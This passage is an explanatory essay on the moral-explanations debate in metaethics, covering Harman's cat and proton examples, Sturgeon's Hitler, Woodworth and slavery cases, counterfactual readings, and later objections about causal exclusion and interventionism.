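# Sturgeon's Hitler example and the debate over moral explanations

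## Harman's 1977 argument that moral facts explain nothing we observe

The debate over moral explanations belongs to metaethics, which studies what moral judgments are and what, if anything, could make them true. People often explain an action by citing the person's character, sometimes in moral terms, as in "Hitler did it because he was depraved." Philosophers disagree about whether there is such a fact as Hitler's depravity and, if so, whether it helps explain what he did or what people now believe about him. The dispute began in 1977, when the Princeton philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of his book *The Nature of Morality*, that moral facts do not seem to explain anything we observe. The Hitler example comes from the reply that Nicholas Sturgeon of Cornell University published in 1985.

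### The positions and the terms

Moral facts, if there are any, are facts such as that an act was wrong or that a person was depraved. Moral realists hold that such facts exist and do not depend on what anyone thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this independence with a diamond, which consists of carbon whatever people believe about it but would stop being worth $1,000 if everyone came to value it differently. Realists think the wrongness of torture is independent of people's opinions in the same way that the diamond's composition is.

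Some opponents of realism deny that there are moral facts. Error theorists think that moral judgments are meant to describe facts but always fail to, much as an atheist thinks of the sentence "God loves you". Expressivists think that moral judgments express attitudes such as disapproval and do not primarily describe facts. A. J. Ayer held a blunt early version of expressivism in the 1930s, on which saying that stealing money is wrong is roughly like saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. Harman calls the denial of moral facts, moral truths and moral knowledge "nihilism". His "extreme" nihilist regards morality as an illusion and would give it up, while his "moderate" nihilist keeps moral language to voice feelings or issue imperatives, a view close to expressivism.

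Most philosophers on all sides accept supervenience, the principle that two things cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. A second act that matched the first in the sum, the method, the client's trust and all the consequences could not have been right. The principle concerns only how moral and non-moral features vary together, so it leaves open why they do and whether the moral features have any effects. It also does not favor realism by itself. R. M. Hare, who was not a realist, explained it as a demand for consistency. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* recounts, he held that it is irrational to commend a thing for its non-moral features and then refuse to commend another with exactly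 the same features.

The idea of a best explanation matters most to Harman's argument, and his own 1965 paper had brought "inference to the best explanation" into general use. Someone who reasons this way accepts the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals do, where "better" covers such things as simplicity, plausibility and not being ad hoc. In his lecture handout *The Explanatory Argument for Nihilism* (2022), Selim Berker counts one fact as evidence of this kind for a second if and only if the second is part of the best explanation of the first. Tracks in the snow, for example, are evidence of a fox if a fox best explains the tracks. A supposed fact that is never part of the best explanation of anything gets no support from this sort of reasoning.

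### The cat and the proton

Harman starts by asking whether anyone can test a moral principle the way scientists test theirs. His example is the principle that one should always choose to have five people alive and one dead rather than one alive and five dead. In the first case, a doctor in an emergency room has six accident victims and can save either the five less seriously injured or, by devoting all resources to him, the sixth. Saving the five seems right, so the case confirms the principle. In a second case, five patients each need a different organ, and a healthy man with the right tissue type is in the hospital for routine tests. The principle implies that the doctor should kill him for his organs. Surely that would be wrong, so the principle fails the test.

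Both tests, however, compare a principle with someone's feelings about an imagined case. Physicists also run thought experiments, relying on a trained sense of what ought to happen, but they can make observations in the laboratory too. Harman considers whether ethics has anything like these observations. He imagines someone who rounds a corner and finds young hoodlums pouring gasoline on a cat and setting it alight. This person sees that the act is wrong without having to work it out. Harman then asks whether the reaction is due to the actual wrongness of the act or only to a moral sense that the observer owes to his upbringing.

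Harman thinks that all observation depends on theory, so he rejects the suggestion that the physicist observes while the moralist merely interprets. To see children burning a cat, a person has to know something about childhood, animals, gasoline and fire, and with different theories he would see something else in the same pattern of light. Moral concepts likewise get their content from their place in a system of beliefs. If an observation is any opinion that arises directly from perception, then there are moral observations, and they can count against a person's moral principles. He may then revise the principle or decide that he was biased, as happens in science.

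This concession makes Harman's argument harder to dismiss, because the argument avoids a mistake made by an older one. Viggiano (2007), in *Moral Explanations and Ethical Naturalism*, describes the older argument, which held that ethics differs from science because moral principles have no observable consequences. That argument rests on a poor account of science, since scientific principles taken one at a time have no observable consequences either.

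Harman finds the difference by asking why the observer came to think what he thought. Suppose a physicist is testing a theory with a cloud chamber, a device in which a passing particle leaves a trail of vapor. He sees a trail and thinks at once, "There goes a proton." He thinks this partly because he accepts a certain theory and knows his apparatus. But it is also reasonable to suppose that a proton went through the chamber and caused the trail, which reflected light to his eye. Because the explanation of his thought includes the proton, his having the thought supports the theory. If his psychology alone explained the thought just as well, it would not be evidence for the proton or the theory.

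The observer of the cat thinks, just as immediately, "That's wrong." To explain why he thinks so, it is reasonable to assume that the children are burning a cat, that he sees them do it, and that he has a moral sensibility that makes him react this way. Harman finds nothing to add to this explanation, and whether the act really is wrong seems to him "totally irrelevant" to why the observer judges it wrong. A proton can affect what a physicist sees, but there does not seem to be any way for wrongness to affect anyone's senses. The judgment is therefore evidence about the observer and the fire, but apparently not about moral facts.

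### Where the chain breaks

A reader may object that moral principles do explain something here, since the principle that it is wrong to cause unnecessary suffering explains why burning the cat is wrong. Harman agrees, and he traces the objection to an ambiguity in the word "observation". It can mean what a person observes, here that the act is wrong, or the observing itself, here the person's thinking so at that moment. A moral principle may well explain why the act is wrong, but it does not seem to explain why the person had the thought, and it was the physicist's having his thought that supported the theory of protons. Berker notes that Harman's usage is a little odd, because it allows someone to "observe" that an act is wrong when it is not. But it also lets Harman describe the moral observer without assuming that there are any moral facts to observe.

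In the physicist's case, the theory explains the proton, the proton explains the trail, and the trail explains the physicist's thought. In the moral case, the principle explains the wrongness of the act, but the wrongness does not appear to explain the act itself, which is what the observer sees.

Viggiano uses an example to show why the break falls at that point. Suppose two physicists disagree about whether a gas emits protons under certain conditions. If one reports a proton only because her general theory predicts one under those conditions, she is applying a belief she already held and gives her colleague no reason to agree. If she points to a vapor trail, she does give him a reason, because both accept that protons cause such trails. The trail is an effect of the disputed proton. In ethics, people recognize an act as wrong by noticing, for instance, that it is torture, but its being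 torture seems to be what makes it wrong, not an effect of its wrongness. A person who doubts that torturing animals is wrong can therefore watch the cat burn and keep his doubt. Viggiano does not accept Harman's argument, but he considers it a fair challenge to anyone who believes that moral knowledge resembles scientific knowledge.

Harman considers a case in which wrongness might seem to explain an act. Perhaps the children are perverse and burn the cat simply "because it is wrong". The wrongness would then explain what they do and, indirectly, what the observer sees. Harman thinks this is probably an illusion, because the children act on their belief that burning the cat is wrong. This reply works here, since they would behave in the same way if their belief were false. It is less clear that the reply covers explanations from character, because someone who says that Hitler acted out of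 depravity does not mean that Hitler believed himself depraved and acted on that belief.

### The comparison with mathematics

Some respectable hypotheses are connected to observation only indirectly. This is true of some claims about black holes, because no signal comes out of a black hole. Mathematics is a harder case for Harman's argument. Nobody perceives the number 12, and numbers affect the senses no more than moral facts do. If that were enough to discredit a subject, it would discredit arithmetic as well as ethics.

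Harman answers that mathematics has indirect support. Physicists constantly rely on mathematical principles to explain their observations, and an observation is evidence for whatever best explains it, so the observations that support physics also support the mathematics. Purely moral assumptions never seem to play a part in such explanations.

The answer changes what Harman has to show. We have reason to accept mathematical facts because they help explain physical observations, whether or not they explain why anyone believes that 5 + 7 = 12. Moral facts could presumably earn acceptance in the same indirect way. Berker concludes that Harman's crucial claim must be that no moral fact is ever part of the best explanation of any non-moral fact, which is wider than his talk of moral observation suggests. A single case in which someone's depravity really explained a killing would refute this claim,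 even if no bystander ever formed a moral opinion about the killing.

### Why Harman did not conclude that there are no moral facts

In his second chapter, "Nihilism and naturalism", Harman sets out the argument for nihilism that his first chapter suggests:

1. Moral hypotheses never help to explain why anyone observes anything.
2. There can be evidence for hypotheses of a certain sort only if hypotheses of that sort sometimes help to explain observations.
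3. So there is no evidence for anyone's moral opinions.

A nihilist adds that there are no moral facts, which would account for the first premise, since what does not exist cannot explain anything. Harman takes this position seriously even though extreme nihilism implies that slavery is not unjust and that Hitler's extermination camps were not immoral. He does not regard this as a refutation, since people once found it hard to believe that the earth was round. Moderate nihilism is easier to accept, because on that view people who expect moral judgments to explain observations misunderstand them, as if they expected the cry "Alas!" to explain something. Yet it too conflicts with ordinary speech, in which people call moral remarks true and say they know that they ought to keep a promise.

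Harman does not endorse the argument, because he thinks its second premise is too strong. Facts about the average American never help to explain what anyone observes about a particular American. Yet there is plenty of evidence for them, because they can be defined in terms of facts about individual Americans, which do explain observations. Harman also uses the example of color. A scientist might explain color vision entirely by the physical characteristics of surfaces, the wavelengths of light, and the eye and nervous system, without mentioning that anything is colored. This would show only that facts about color are nothing over and above these physical and psychological facts, not that there are no colors.

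Moral facts might be reducible in the same way, which would vindicate ethical naturalism, the doctrine that moral facts are facts of nature. Harman illustrates how a reduction could go with a good watch, one that does what people want of a watch. Its goodness may explain nothing, but its accuracy explains why it agrees with the time announcements on the radio, and perhaps its goodness consists in facts of that kind. A reduction is harder to give for the case of the man in Room 306, whose interests conflict with those of five dying patients, because nobody has specified, except vaguely, which interests bear on what the doctor ought to do, or how. Harman does not think this vagueness rules out a reduction. He also rejects the best-known general argument against naturalism, the "open question" argument, according to which one can always grant that an act has some natural feature and still ask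 whether one ought to do it. He replies that someone ignorant of chemistry can ask whether water is H2O, even though it is.

So a reduction is possible, but Harman doubts that the comparison with the average American or with colors gives anyone a reason to believe in moral facts as things stand. Facts about the average American explain no observations, but there is an exact recipe for constructing them out of facts that do. No one has such a recipe for moral facts. There is probably no exact recipe for colors either, but people still cite colors in explanations. They say that a cloth looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue, and an explanation in terms of surface physics would be far more complicated. Harman thinks that moral facts lack this advantage as well. There never seems to be any point, "even in practice", in explaining someone's moral observations by what is actually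 right or wrong. It always seems more accurate to cite the person's moral views and sensibility.

Harman therefore concludes only that it "remains problematic" whether there is any reason to suppose that moral facts exist. He was not a moral skeptic. Cline (2015) points out in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* that Harman answers his own challenge later in the same book with a reductive naturalism, on which moral properties explain things because they are identical with certain descriptive properties that do. The challenge is therefore mainly a problem for those who want to accept moral facts without reducing them. Their case depends on his remark about practice, since we can accept colors without an exact reduction only because people find it useful to cite them. Harman supports that remark with very few examples, all of which concern the rightness or wrongness of acts and none the character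 of the person acting.

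## Sturgeon's 1985 reply and the Hitler example

Sturgeon's reply, "Moral Explanations" (1985), depends largely on explanations that cite a person's character. It appeared in David Copp and David Zimmerman's collection. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord reprinted it in *Essays on Moral Realism* (1988), as did Andrew Fisher and Simon Kirchin in *Arguing about Metaethics* (2006). Sturgeon restated his position in "Moral Explanations Defended", a chapter in Dreier's *Contemporary Debates in Moral Theory* (2006).

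In this debate, a moral explanation cites a moral fact or uses a moral term to say why something happened or why someone believed something. Historians might instead use the phrase for explanations that cite people's moral convictions. Harman can accept these, since a conviction can move people whether or not it is true. Sturgeon makes the stronger claim that the truth of a moral judgment sometimes helps explain what happens.

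### From moral judgments to any non-moral fact

Harman's stated claim concerns only the moral judgments that people form on the spot, but Sturgeon uses Hitler to show that it commits Harman to a broader claim. Someone who learns of Hitler's deeds may think, "What a morally depraved person." If Hitler's depravity helped to produce some of those deeds, and the deeds helped to produce the thought, then the depravity is part of the explanation of the thought. A moral fact would then help to explain a moral judgment. To keep his claim about judgments, Harman has to deny that depravity played any role in Hitler's deeds.

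This argument assumes that whatever helps to explain a cause also helps to explain its effect. Harman cannot easily object, because he relies on the same assumption when he explains the physicist's thought by the vapor trail and the vapor trail by the proton.

Nick Zangwill, who wrote the opposing chapter in Dreier's collection, thinks Harman is not committed to the wider claim. Zangwill grants that Hitler's depravity could shape world events but denies that moral facts ever explain our beliefs in them. Sturgeon finds this hard to believe, because if depravity can change the course of history, it would be strange if it could not also cause something as small as one person's belief that Hitler was depraved.

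Sturgeon therefore reads Harman's thesis as widely as Berker does, as the claim that moral facts are never part of the best explanation of any non-moral fact. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* points out that "best" matters here. Harman has to mean that an explanation with moral facts is never better than a rival without them. If he meant only that some explanation of our beliefs leaves out moral facts, his argument would also support skepticism about physics, which he wants to avoid, because some explanation of a physicist's beliefs leaves out protons.

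By 2006 Sturgeon thought even this standard was too strict. Religious and secular explanations of an apparent miracle usually exclude each other, but a moral explanation of the rise of opposition to slavery need not exclude a non-moral one, so a reasonable person could accept both without deciding which is better. He asks only whether moral explanations are reasonable to believe. That standard is easier to meet, but meeting it establishes less, because evidence does not support an explanation merely because it is compatible with another that already accounts for the evidence. Sturgeon concedes that we might be suspicious of moral explanations if they never contributed any insight of their own.

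### Hitler, Woodworth and slavery

The three best-known examples in the essay are historical. The first is the claim that Hitler did what he did, including instigating the Holocaust, because he was morally depraved.

Sturgeon's next example concerns the Donner Party, emigrants trapped and starving in the Sierra Nevada in the winter of 1846–47. Selim Woodworth, a midshipman in the United States Navy, volunteered to help rescue them and took command of the effort. He set out with supplies in February 1847 but failed to meet the rescue parties who were expecting him in the mountains. Sturgeon cites the explanation that Woodworth was "no damned good". A lecturer in Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) elaborates, describing Woodworth as vain, indecisive, unwilling to keep his commitments and indifferent to the people he was supposed to help.

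Sturgeon's slavery example is wider in scope. Slavery was a very old institution and existed throughout the New World, but vigorous and widespread moral opposition to it arose only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France, and French- and English-speaking North America. Sturgeon considers the explanation that slavery in North America was "much worse than previous forms of slavery in Latin America" (p. 131 of the 2006 reprint). If this is right, a moral fact helps to explain both what people came to believe and what they did about it. Historical evidence about how enslaved people lived in the two regions could count against this explanation.

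Harman had said that there never seems to be any point in citing what is actually right or wrong, even in practice. Sturgeon replies that people do this all the time, explaining actions by good and bad character, and revolutions by poverty and injustice. The speakers in Plato's *Republic* disagree about what justice is and whether it makes a person's life go better, but none of them doubts that it could have such an effect. This habit does not prove that the explanations are true, and a thorough moral skeptic will reject them all, just as a convinced atheist rejects explanations that cite God. But Harman was supposed to give people who are not yet skeptics a reason to become skeptical, and such people find many of these explanations plausible.

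Sturgeon also explains what a moral term can add. A good causal explanation describes the cause at the right level of generality, with the relevant detail and no more. The American anti-slavery movement, for example, may have been responding to the injustice of slavery or only to some particular way in which slavery was unjust. Which it was depends on how the movement responded, or would have responded, to other forms of injustice. Its early alliance with the women's rights movement and their later split are evidence about this. If its members were responding to injustice as such, an explanation that mentioned only specific hardships would misdescribe the cause. Sturgeon leaves the answer to historical research, and insists only that nobody can know in advance that the moral explanation will be the worse one.

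Viggiano contrasted a vapor trail, which is an effect of the proton, with the features by which people recognize an act as wrong, which are not effects of its wrongness. The Hitler example also bears on this contrast, because few people judge Hitler by examining the psychological traits that make up his depravity. They learn what he did and infer the character that led him to do it, much as a physicist infers a proton from a trail. Viggiano concludes that moral judgments do not always rest on the features that make a thing good or bad, and that at least part of moral thinking aims at causal explanation.

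### The counterfactual test and its two readings

Sturgeon proposes a counterfactual test of whether a cited fact is relevant, based on whether the thing explained would still have happened if the fact had not held. According to the principle behind the test, quoted by MIT OpenCourseWare, when an assumption contributes nothing to explaining an event, the event would have happened even if the assumption were false, and we could have explained it equally well. So if the event would not have happened if the assumption were false, the assumption does contribute something.

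The question "What if Hitler had not been depraved?" has two readings. On the ordinary reading, which Sturgeon considers more natural, we let everything change that would have had to change. By supervenience, a Hitler who was not depraved would have differed from the actual one in some non-moral way. Our moral beliefs tell us roughly how, since we think only a depraved person would order the extermination of millions of people and start a world war. So a Hitler who was not depraved would have lacked the racist, paranoid and self-aggrandizing traits that led to his orders. He would not have given the orders, and we would probably not have judged him depraved. His depravity therefore passes the test as an explanation of both his deeds and our judgment.

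Harman could answer that Hitler acted on his beliefs and desires, and that it makes no difference whether he was also depraved. As Pomona College presents the exchange, Sturgeon replies that having those beliefs and desires is what made Hitler depraved, so he could not have had them without being depraved.

On the other reading, the fixed-facts reading, we keep Hitler's psychology and deeds the same and suppose only that he was not depraved. He would then give the same orders, and we would still judge him depraved, so his depravity fails the test. But according to our moral beliefs, no such case is possible, since a man with that mind who did those things would be depraved. To take the case seriously, we have to suppose that these beliefs are wildly mistaken about what depravity is.

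The proton example has the same two readings. On the ordinary reading, if there had been no proton, there would have been no vapor trail, as the physicist's theory implies, so she would not have thought that a proton was passing. On the fixed-facts reading, we keep the trail and her training but suppose that there was no proton, so her theory is wrong about what such trails indicate. In that case she would still have thought that a proton was passing.

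| Cited fact | Ordinary reading: everything changes that would have to change | Fixed-facts reading: only the cited fact goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hitler's depravity | He lacks the traits that led to his orders, does not give them, and we probably do not judge him depraved. The depravity passes. | He has the same mind and gives the same orders, and we still judge him depraved. The depravity fails. |
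| The proton | No trail forms, and the physicist does not think that a proton is passing. The proton passes. | The trail is there anyway, and the physicist still thinks that a proton is passing. The proton fails. |

Ethics and physics get the same result on each reading. Harman finds a contrast between them only if he uses the ordinary reading for the proton and the fixed-facts reading for moral facts. This parity argument of Sturgeon's also applies to the example of the burning cat. If the children had not been acting wrongly, they would not have been committing pointless cruelty, and the observer would probably not have condemned them.

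In his 2006 chapter for Dreier, Sturgeon suggests why the fixed-facts reading can seem compelling. Someone who wants the explanation least likely to be mistaken will assume as little as possible. They will explain the physicist's thought by her training and the trail, and the moral observer's thought by his upbringing and the fire. Someone who wants to fit these thoughts into a wider picture of the world will rely on a theory that seems reasonable, and so will mention the proton and the wrongness of the act. Either approach may be sensible, but neither favors physics over ethics.

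In the proton case, the fixed-facts reading keeps an effect of the proton in place, whereas in the Hitler case it keeps both his deeds and the traits that make him depraved. Sturgeon accepts that moral theories normally link a moral fact to the features it depends on, and that scientific theories do not always make such a link. He thinks this difference leaves the parity argument intact, but critics can use it to argue that depravity is epiphenomenal, meaning that it depends on traits that cause the deeds and has no effects of its own.

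### Whether the argument begs the question

The ordinary reading favors Sturgeon only because he relies on background moral theory, the moral beliefs we use to judge which non-moral features make something wrong or someone depraved. This looks circular, since Harman's challenge was meant to cast doubt on those beliefs.

Whether Sturgeon's reply is circular depends on what he is trying to show. Harman argued that moral facts would be irrelevant to what we observe even if they existed. To assess this claim, we have to suppose that there are moral facts, roughly where we ordinarily take them to be, and ask what difference they would make. Sturgeon assumes them for the sake of argument, as MIT OpenCourseWare stresses. Similarly, an atheist can agree that a god who answered prayers would affect who recovers from illness. If the supposed moral facts turn out to be relevant, Harman loses his reason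 for doubting them, but their existence is still unproved. Pomona College summarizes the reply more boldly, as an argument that moral facts must exist, since they explain things and could not do so otherwise. That argument is valid, but it needs the premise that some moral explanations are true, which a committed skeptic will not grant.

Sturgeon also thinks that relying on background theory is legitimate in itself. No one can tell whether a proton explains a trail without relying on any physics, and Harman agrees that scientific observation depends on theory. As Viggiano reconstructs the argument, we cannot decide from a neutral standpoint whether moral facts explain anything, any more than we can in physics, so we have to use the moral theory that seems best to us. If we had good reason to distrust that theory, we would also have reason to distrust the explanations, but Harman's argument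 was supposed to provide that reason, so it cannot assume that we already have it.

Sturgeon must also explain where the background theory comes from. If we need moral knowledge to learn from moral observation, that knowledge cannot all come from earlier observations, because they required moral knowledge too. Sturgeon answers with John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium. We start with many moral views, some of them false, and adjust them against one another and against empirical evidence. If our initial views are close enough to the truth, and in the right ways, the process can become reliable enough to yield knowledge. He gives the same account of physics, whose observations also presuppose theory. The parity between ethics and physics therefore holds here too, but the answer depends on our having started with good enough views. Sturgeon believes we have good reason to think our procedures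 are reliable in both subjects, though he does not argue for this in the chapter.

### Cornell realism

The reply is part of a broader position, Cornell realism, which Sturgeon developed along with Richard Boyd and David Brink. Cornell realists hold that moral properties are natural properties, that we cannot reduce them to non-moral ones, and that they help explain what happens. Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) starts from scientific realism, the doctrine that scientific theories describe real phenomena and that ordinary scientific methods are a reliable way to learn about them. Boyd treats moral goodness as a cluster of human goods that psychological and social mechanisms hold together.

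Other naturalists give shorter formulas. *Realism Moral* (2014) lists several, including that being valuable is the same as being pleasant, or as being what a person would still prefer if fully informed. Such a formula would let moral facts explain whatever pleasure or preference explains, which is essentially how Harman thought they might survive his challenge. Cornell realists do without such a formula, so their case for moral properties depends on those properties explaining things in their own right, and it matters a great deal to them whether the explanation from Hitler's depravity is a good one.

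A student at Pomona College suggested that if "no damned good" simply means vain, indecisive and indifferent to others, Sturgeon's claim about Woodworth is true by definition and of little interest. The lecturer compared the link between these traits and being no good to "water is H2O", which looks like a definition but was discovered by investigation and could in principle turn out to be false. He also took Sturgeon to hold that the facts about Woodworth's traits are identical to the fact that he was no good. Even if they are, that identity applies only to Woodworth. Other people are no good because of quite different faults, and Sturgeon doubts that we can always state in non-moral words what a moral term applies to. The Cornell realist must also explain how we make discoveries about character like the one about water, which the lecturer admits is not easy.

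### Judgments that fail and the problem of disagreement

Sturgeon does not claim that every moral judgment passes the test. Whether a judgment passes is usually an empirical question about the person who makes it. MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates this with someone who hates children and assumes that any children having fun must be doing something wrong. He would have condemned the children with the cat whatever they were doing, so the wrongness of their act does not explain his judgment, even though it is correct.

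In Dreier's collection, Sturgeon discusses an example outside morality from Joseph Horowitz's 1987 book on the conductor Arturo Toscanini. According to Horowitz, Toscanini was a great conductor and much of the American public believed that he was, but his greatness did not explain their belief. They believed it because the president of RCA promoted him skillfully, an insecure public wanted an Old World hero, and Toscanini was well known for opposing fascism. Horowitz needed extensive evidence from cultural history to make this case. Sturgeon takes this as a reason to doubt that philosophers could establish, without any such research, that the same is true of all evaluative beliefs.

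If the parity argument works, a skeptic needs a reason to distrust moral beliefs that does not come from moral explanations. Sturgeon thinks only one such reason has "any independent weight" (p. 254 of the 1988 reprint), which is that disputed moral questions are hard to settle. People often do not even know what would settle them, and the difficulty seems greater than in the sciences. This difficulty also affects the test itself. Physicists largely agree about what would have happened without the proton because they share a theory, but people with different moral theories may disagree about what would have had to change for an institution to be just, and so about what its injustice explains. Hitler is a clear example partly because hardly anyone disputes that he was depraved.

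Viggiano accepts Sturgeon's use of background theory but denies that disagreement is the only independent problem. Moral talk may aim to explain and still fail. Chemists once explained burning by the release of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, and now explain it by citing oxygen. Explanations that cite character could fail similarly. Some social psychologists maintain that people's situations explain their actions, and that citing stable character traits instead is a basic error. Other researchers dispute this reading of the experiments. If it is correct, though, explanations like Sturgeon's of Hitler and Woodworth face a serious problem even if people agree about morality.

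## From 1986: whether Hitler's depravity does any causal work

The doubts from social psychology apply to every explanation that cites character, including "He did it because he was paranoid." Harman's 1986 criticism of Sturgeon is narrower. Even if Hitler had a stable character that led him to do what he did, we could still ask whether the depravity of that character contributed anything, or whether his hatred and ruthlessness alone caused his actions.

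### Harman's demand for a mechanism

Harman made the criticism in "Moral Explanations of Natural Facts", and Sturgeon answered in the same journal supplement with *Harman on moral explanations of natural facts* (1986). *Can Program Explanation Confer Ontological Rights for the Cornell Realist Variety of Moral Realism?* (Field, 2010) follows the dispute from there to 2009. Harman's main point is that passing the counterfactual test is not enough. Someone who thinks that an act's wrongness helps to explain why people disapprove of it must also give a believable account of how it does so. An account is easy to invent, for instance that wrongness alters the light an act reflects into the observer's eyes. Ronald Dworkin later joked that this would require moral particles, or "morons". If wrongness did have such observable effects, we could test moral claims against them, but nobody can believe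 that story.

Harman supports the point by imagining a moral epiphenomenalist, who believes in moral facts but thinks they have no effects. This person accepts all Sturgeon's claims about how Hitler would have differed without the depravity, and denies only that the depravity helped produce the orders. The shadow of a falling tree is a rough comparison. If the shadow had not crossed the lawn, the tree would not have fallen and the fence would be intact, but the shadow did not break the fence.

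Sturgeon accepts that this position is consistent, but he asks why anyone should hold it. If facts that depend on lower-level facts have no effects, then Hitler's hatred had no effects either, since it depended on the state of his brain. The same would be true of biological and chemical facts, and only the smallest physical particles would cause anything. In 2006 Sturgeon made the point again, using pain as an example. Physicalists hold that pain depends on physical states, but they do not conclude that pain never makes anyone cry out, so he sees no reason to conclude that moral facts alone have no effects.

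This answers anyone who infers that depravity causes nothing merely because it supervenes on other traits. It does less to meet the demand for a mechanism, though here the Hitler example serves Sturgeon better than the burning cat does. Character affects conduct in familiar ways, through what a person wants, fears and fails to care about, so the explanation needs no strange process such as light coming off a depraved man. A critic will reply that hatred and callousness produce the conduct, and that citing depravity adds nothing to the explanation.

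Alexander Miller made a more limited objection in his 2003 textbook on metaethics. Sturgeon had originally treated passing the counterfactual test as sufficient for relevance, but he concedes that an epiphenomenalist can consistently accept the same counterfactuals. Miller argued that this makes the test insufficient, whether or not anyone has a reason to be an epiphenomenalist. Miller seems right, so Sturgeon needs some further argument for the claim about Hitler. The counterfactuals may still be evidence for it, as they are in everyday causal reasoning, but they cannot establish it alone.

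### What it would take to change Hitler's depravity

Interventionist theories of causation offer a stricter test. They hold that one thing causes another if we could change the second by intervening on the first, without affecting the second by any other route. A falling barometer precedes a storm but does not cause it, since forcing the needle up would not change the weather. The shadow fails the test for the same reason, since a floodlight could remove it and the tree would still break the fence.

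Depravity is harder to test because nobody can change it alone. It supervenes on Hitler's other characteristics, so any change in it requires some change in them, and they are already among the causes of his orders. Philosophers of mind face the same problem with mental states and the brain states on which they depend. Fazzini's *Fat-handed Interventions, Downward Causation and the Limits of Interventionism* (2025) discusses Michael Baumgartner's objection that every intervention on a mental state is "fat-handed", meaning that it also changes the physical state on which the mental state depends. Baumgartner concludes that interventionists can never show that the mental state has effects of its own.

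James Woodward, a leading interventionist, proposed in 2015 to relax the requirement to hold other properties fixed when the property being changed supervenes on them. Under his proposal, we can let Hitler's traits change along with his depravity. The orders then disappear, so the depravity counts as a cause. Under the strict requirement, we have to change the depravity while holding the traits fixed, which is impossible. These options closely match Sturgeon's ordinary and fixed-facts readings, so a realist who appeals to interventions still has to defend the choice between them.

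*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), which is about agents in general, not morality, rejects Woodward's proposal. It holds that anyone who uses interventions to show that a higher-level property affects the level below must explain how to change the higher level without directly changing the lower. It also asks for the mechanism connecting the two, much as Harman did. But the claim it challenges is that a property acts on the facts it depends on. Sturgeon needs only the weaker claim that Hitler's depravity led to his orders, not that it produced the hatred that helped make him depraved. Baumgartner's objection is more serious for him because it applies to both kinds of effect.

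### Whether hatred and ruthlessness leave anything to explain

Judith Jarvis Thomson criticized moral explanations in *Moral Relativism and Moral Objectivity* (1996), a book in which she and Harman debate whether morality is objective. She defended objectivity but agreed with Harman about what moral facts fail to explain. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the reasoning with an example. Charles believes that Alice is good because she kept her word when it was hard to do so. If her keeping her word explains his belief, her goodness adds nothing to the explanation. Every moral belief has a factual explanation of this sort, so moral facts never add anything. In Hitler's case, his hatred of Jews, his ruthlessness and his belief in conspiracies led him to give the orders, and his depravity was not a further cause.

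Sturgeon replied in "Thomson Against Moral Explanations" (1998). In one part of the reply, cited by Viggiano, he argues that even if moral facts explained nothing, we might still, on certain assumptions, come to know them in a way not too different from the way we know scientific facts. That would protect moral knowledge, but it would not show that depravity explains anything Hitler did. Railton also responded to Harman and Thomson's book, in *Moral explanation and moral objectivity* (1998). In his view, the dispute has no single real issue but raises several, including whether there are moral properties at all and how we could know or talk about them.

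To defend the Hitler example itself, Sturgeon has to deny that depravity and the traits are rival causes. Baysan (2024), in *Arguing About Moral Causation*, explains the problem most precisely, starting from a British scandal. Faulty accounting software led the Post Office to prosecute hundreds of innocent branch managers, and the public was outraged when the story became widely known. We naturally say that the injustice caused the outrage, but the non-moral facts seem sufficient to cause it. According to a principle that Jaegwon Kim made prominent in the philosophy of mind, a sufficient cause excludes any other cause at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination, such as when two bullets from a firing squad arrive together and either would have killed.

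Baysan replies with Karen Bennett's test for overdetermination. Two causes overdetermine a death only if the victim would still have died had either cause occurred without the other. This holds for the two bullets. To apply the test to Hitler, we would have to suppose that he was the same in every natural respect but not depraved, which supervenience rules out. His depravity and his other characteristics are therefore not two separate causes like the bullets, and a realist can reject the principle that one must exclude the other.

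That removes an obstacle, but as Baysan says, it does not show that moral facts cause anything, since epiphenomenalists accept supervenience too. It also creates a problem for Sturgeon. He had argued that moral properties must be natural because they have effects in the natural world, and Baysan thinks the best case for that inference relies on the exclusion principle. Naturalists who give up the principle to save moral causation would need another argument for their naturalism.

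A different objection starts from Viggiano's point that an act is wrong because it is torture, and its being torture is not an effect of its wrongness. He adds, on Harman's behalf, that even when new evidence helps settle a moral question, it may not be an effect of the moral fact. Suppose we believe that acts are wrong if they make people less sensitive to human pain, and psychologists find that burning the cat did this to the children. We would have evidence that the act was wrong, but only because the loss of sensitivity is part of what makes it wrong. Sturgeon cannot answer by defending our use of background moral theory, because the objector already allows us to use it.

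The same holds for cruelty. If Hitler's cruelty was part of what made him depraved, then "He was cruel because he was depraved" does not give a cause of his cruelty. His orders are more plausibly an effect of his depravity, so Viggiano thinks the Hitler example escapes the objection. But someone might say that Hitler became depraved partly through his actions, so that ordering the killings was part of his depravity. Sturgeon needs Hitler's depravity to be a character he had before he gave the orders and could have had without giving them.

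Viggiano prefers to look for moral causes in facts about human flourishing instead. He cites psychologists who explain motivation and mood by the satisfaction of basic needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness to other people. In one set of diary studies, participants recorded their moods, energy and physical symptoms, and the researchers explained the better days by how far people's activities had met these needs. This is the sort of believable account Harman asked for, provided that facts about flourishing are moral facts. Viggiano acknowledges that a critic can raise the same objection here, that the explanation lies in the underlying psychological and physical facts.

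### Program explanation

A realist could also concede that depravity does not itself produce anything but argue that it is still causally relevant. Miller constructed this defense on Sturgeon's behalf, using an idea from Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit that expressivists have also borrowed. Jackson and Pettit distinguish causally efficacious properties, which produce an effect, from causally relevant ones, which belong in a good causal explanation of it. When a keycard opens a door, its magnetic strip is both efficacious and relevant, while its color is neither. They argue that some properties are relevant without being efficacious.

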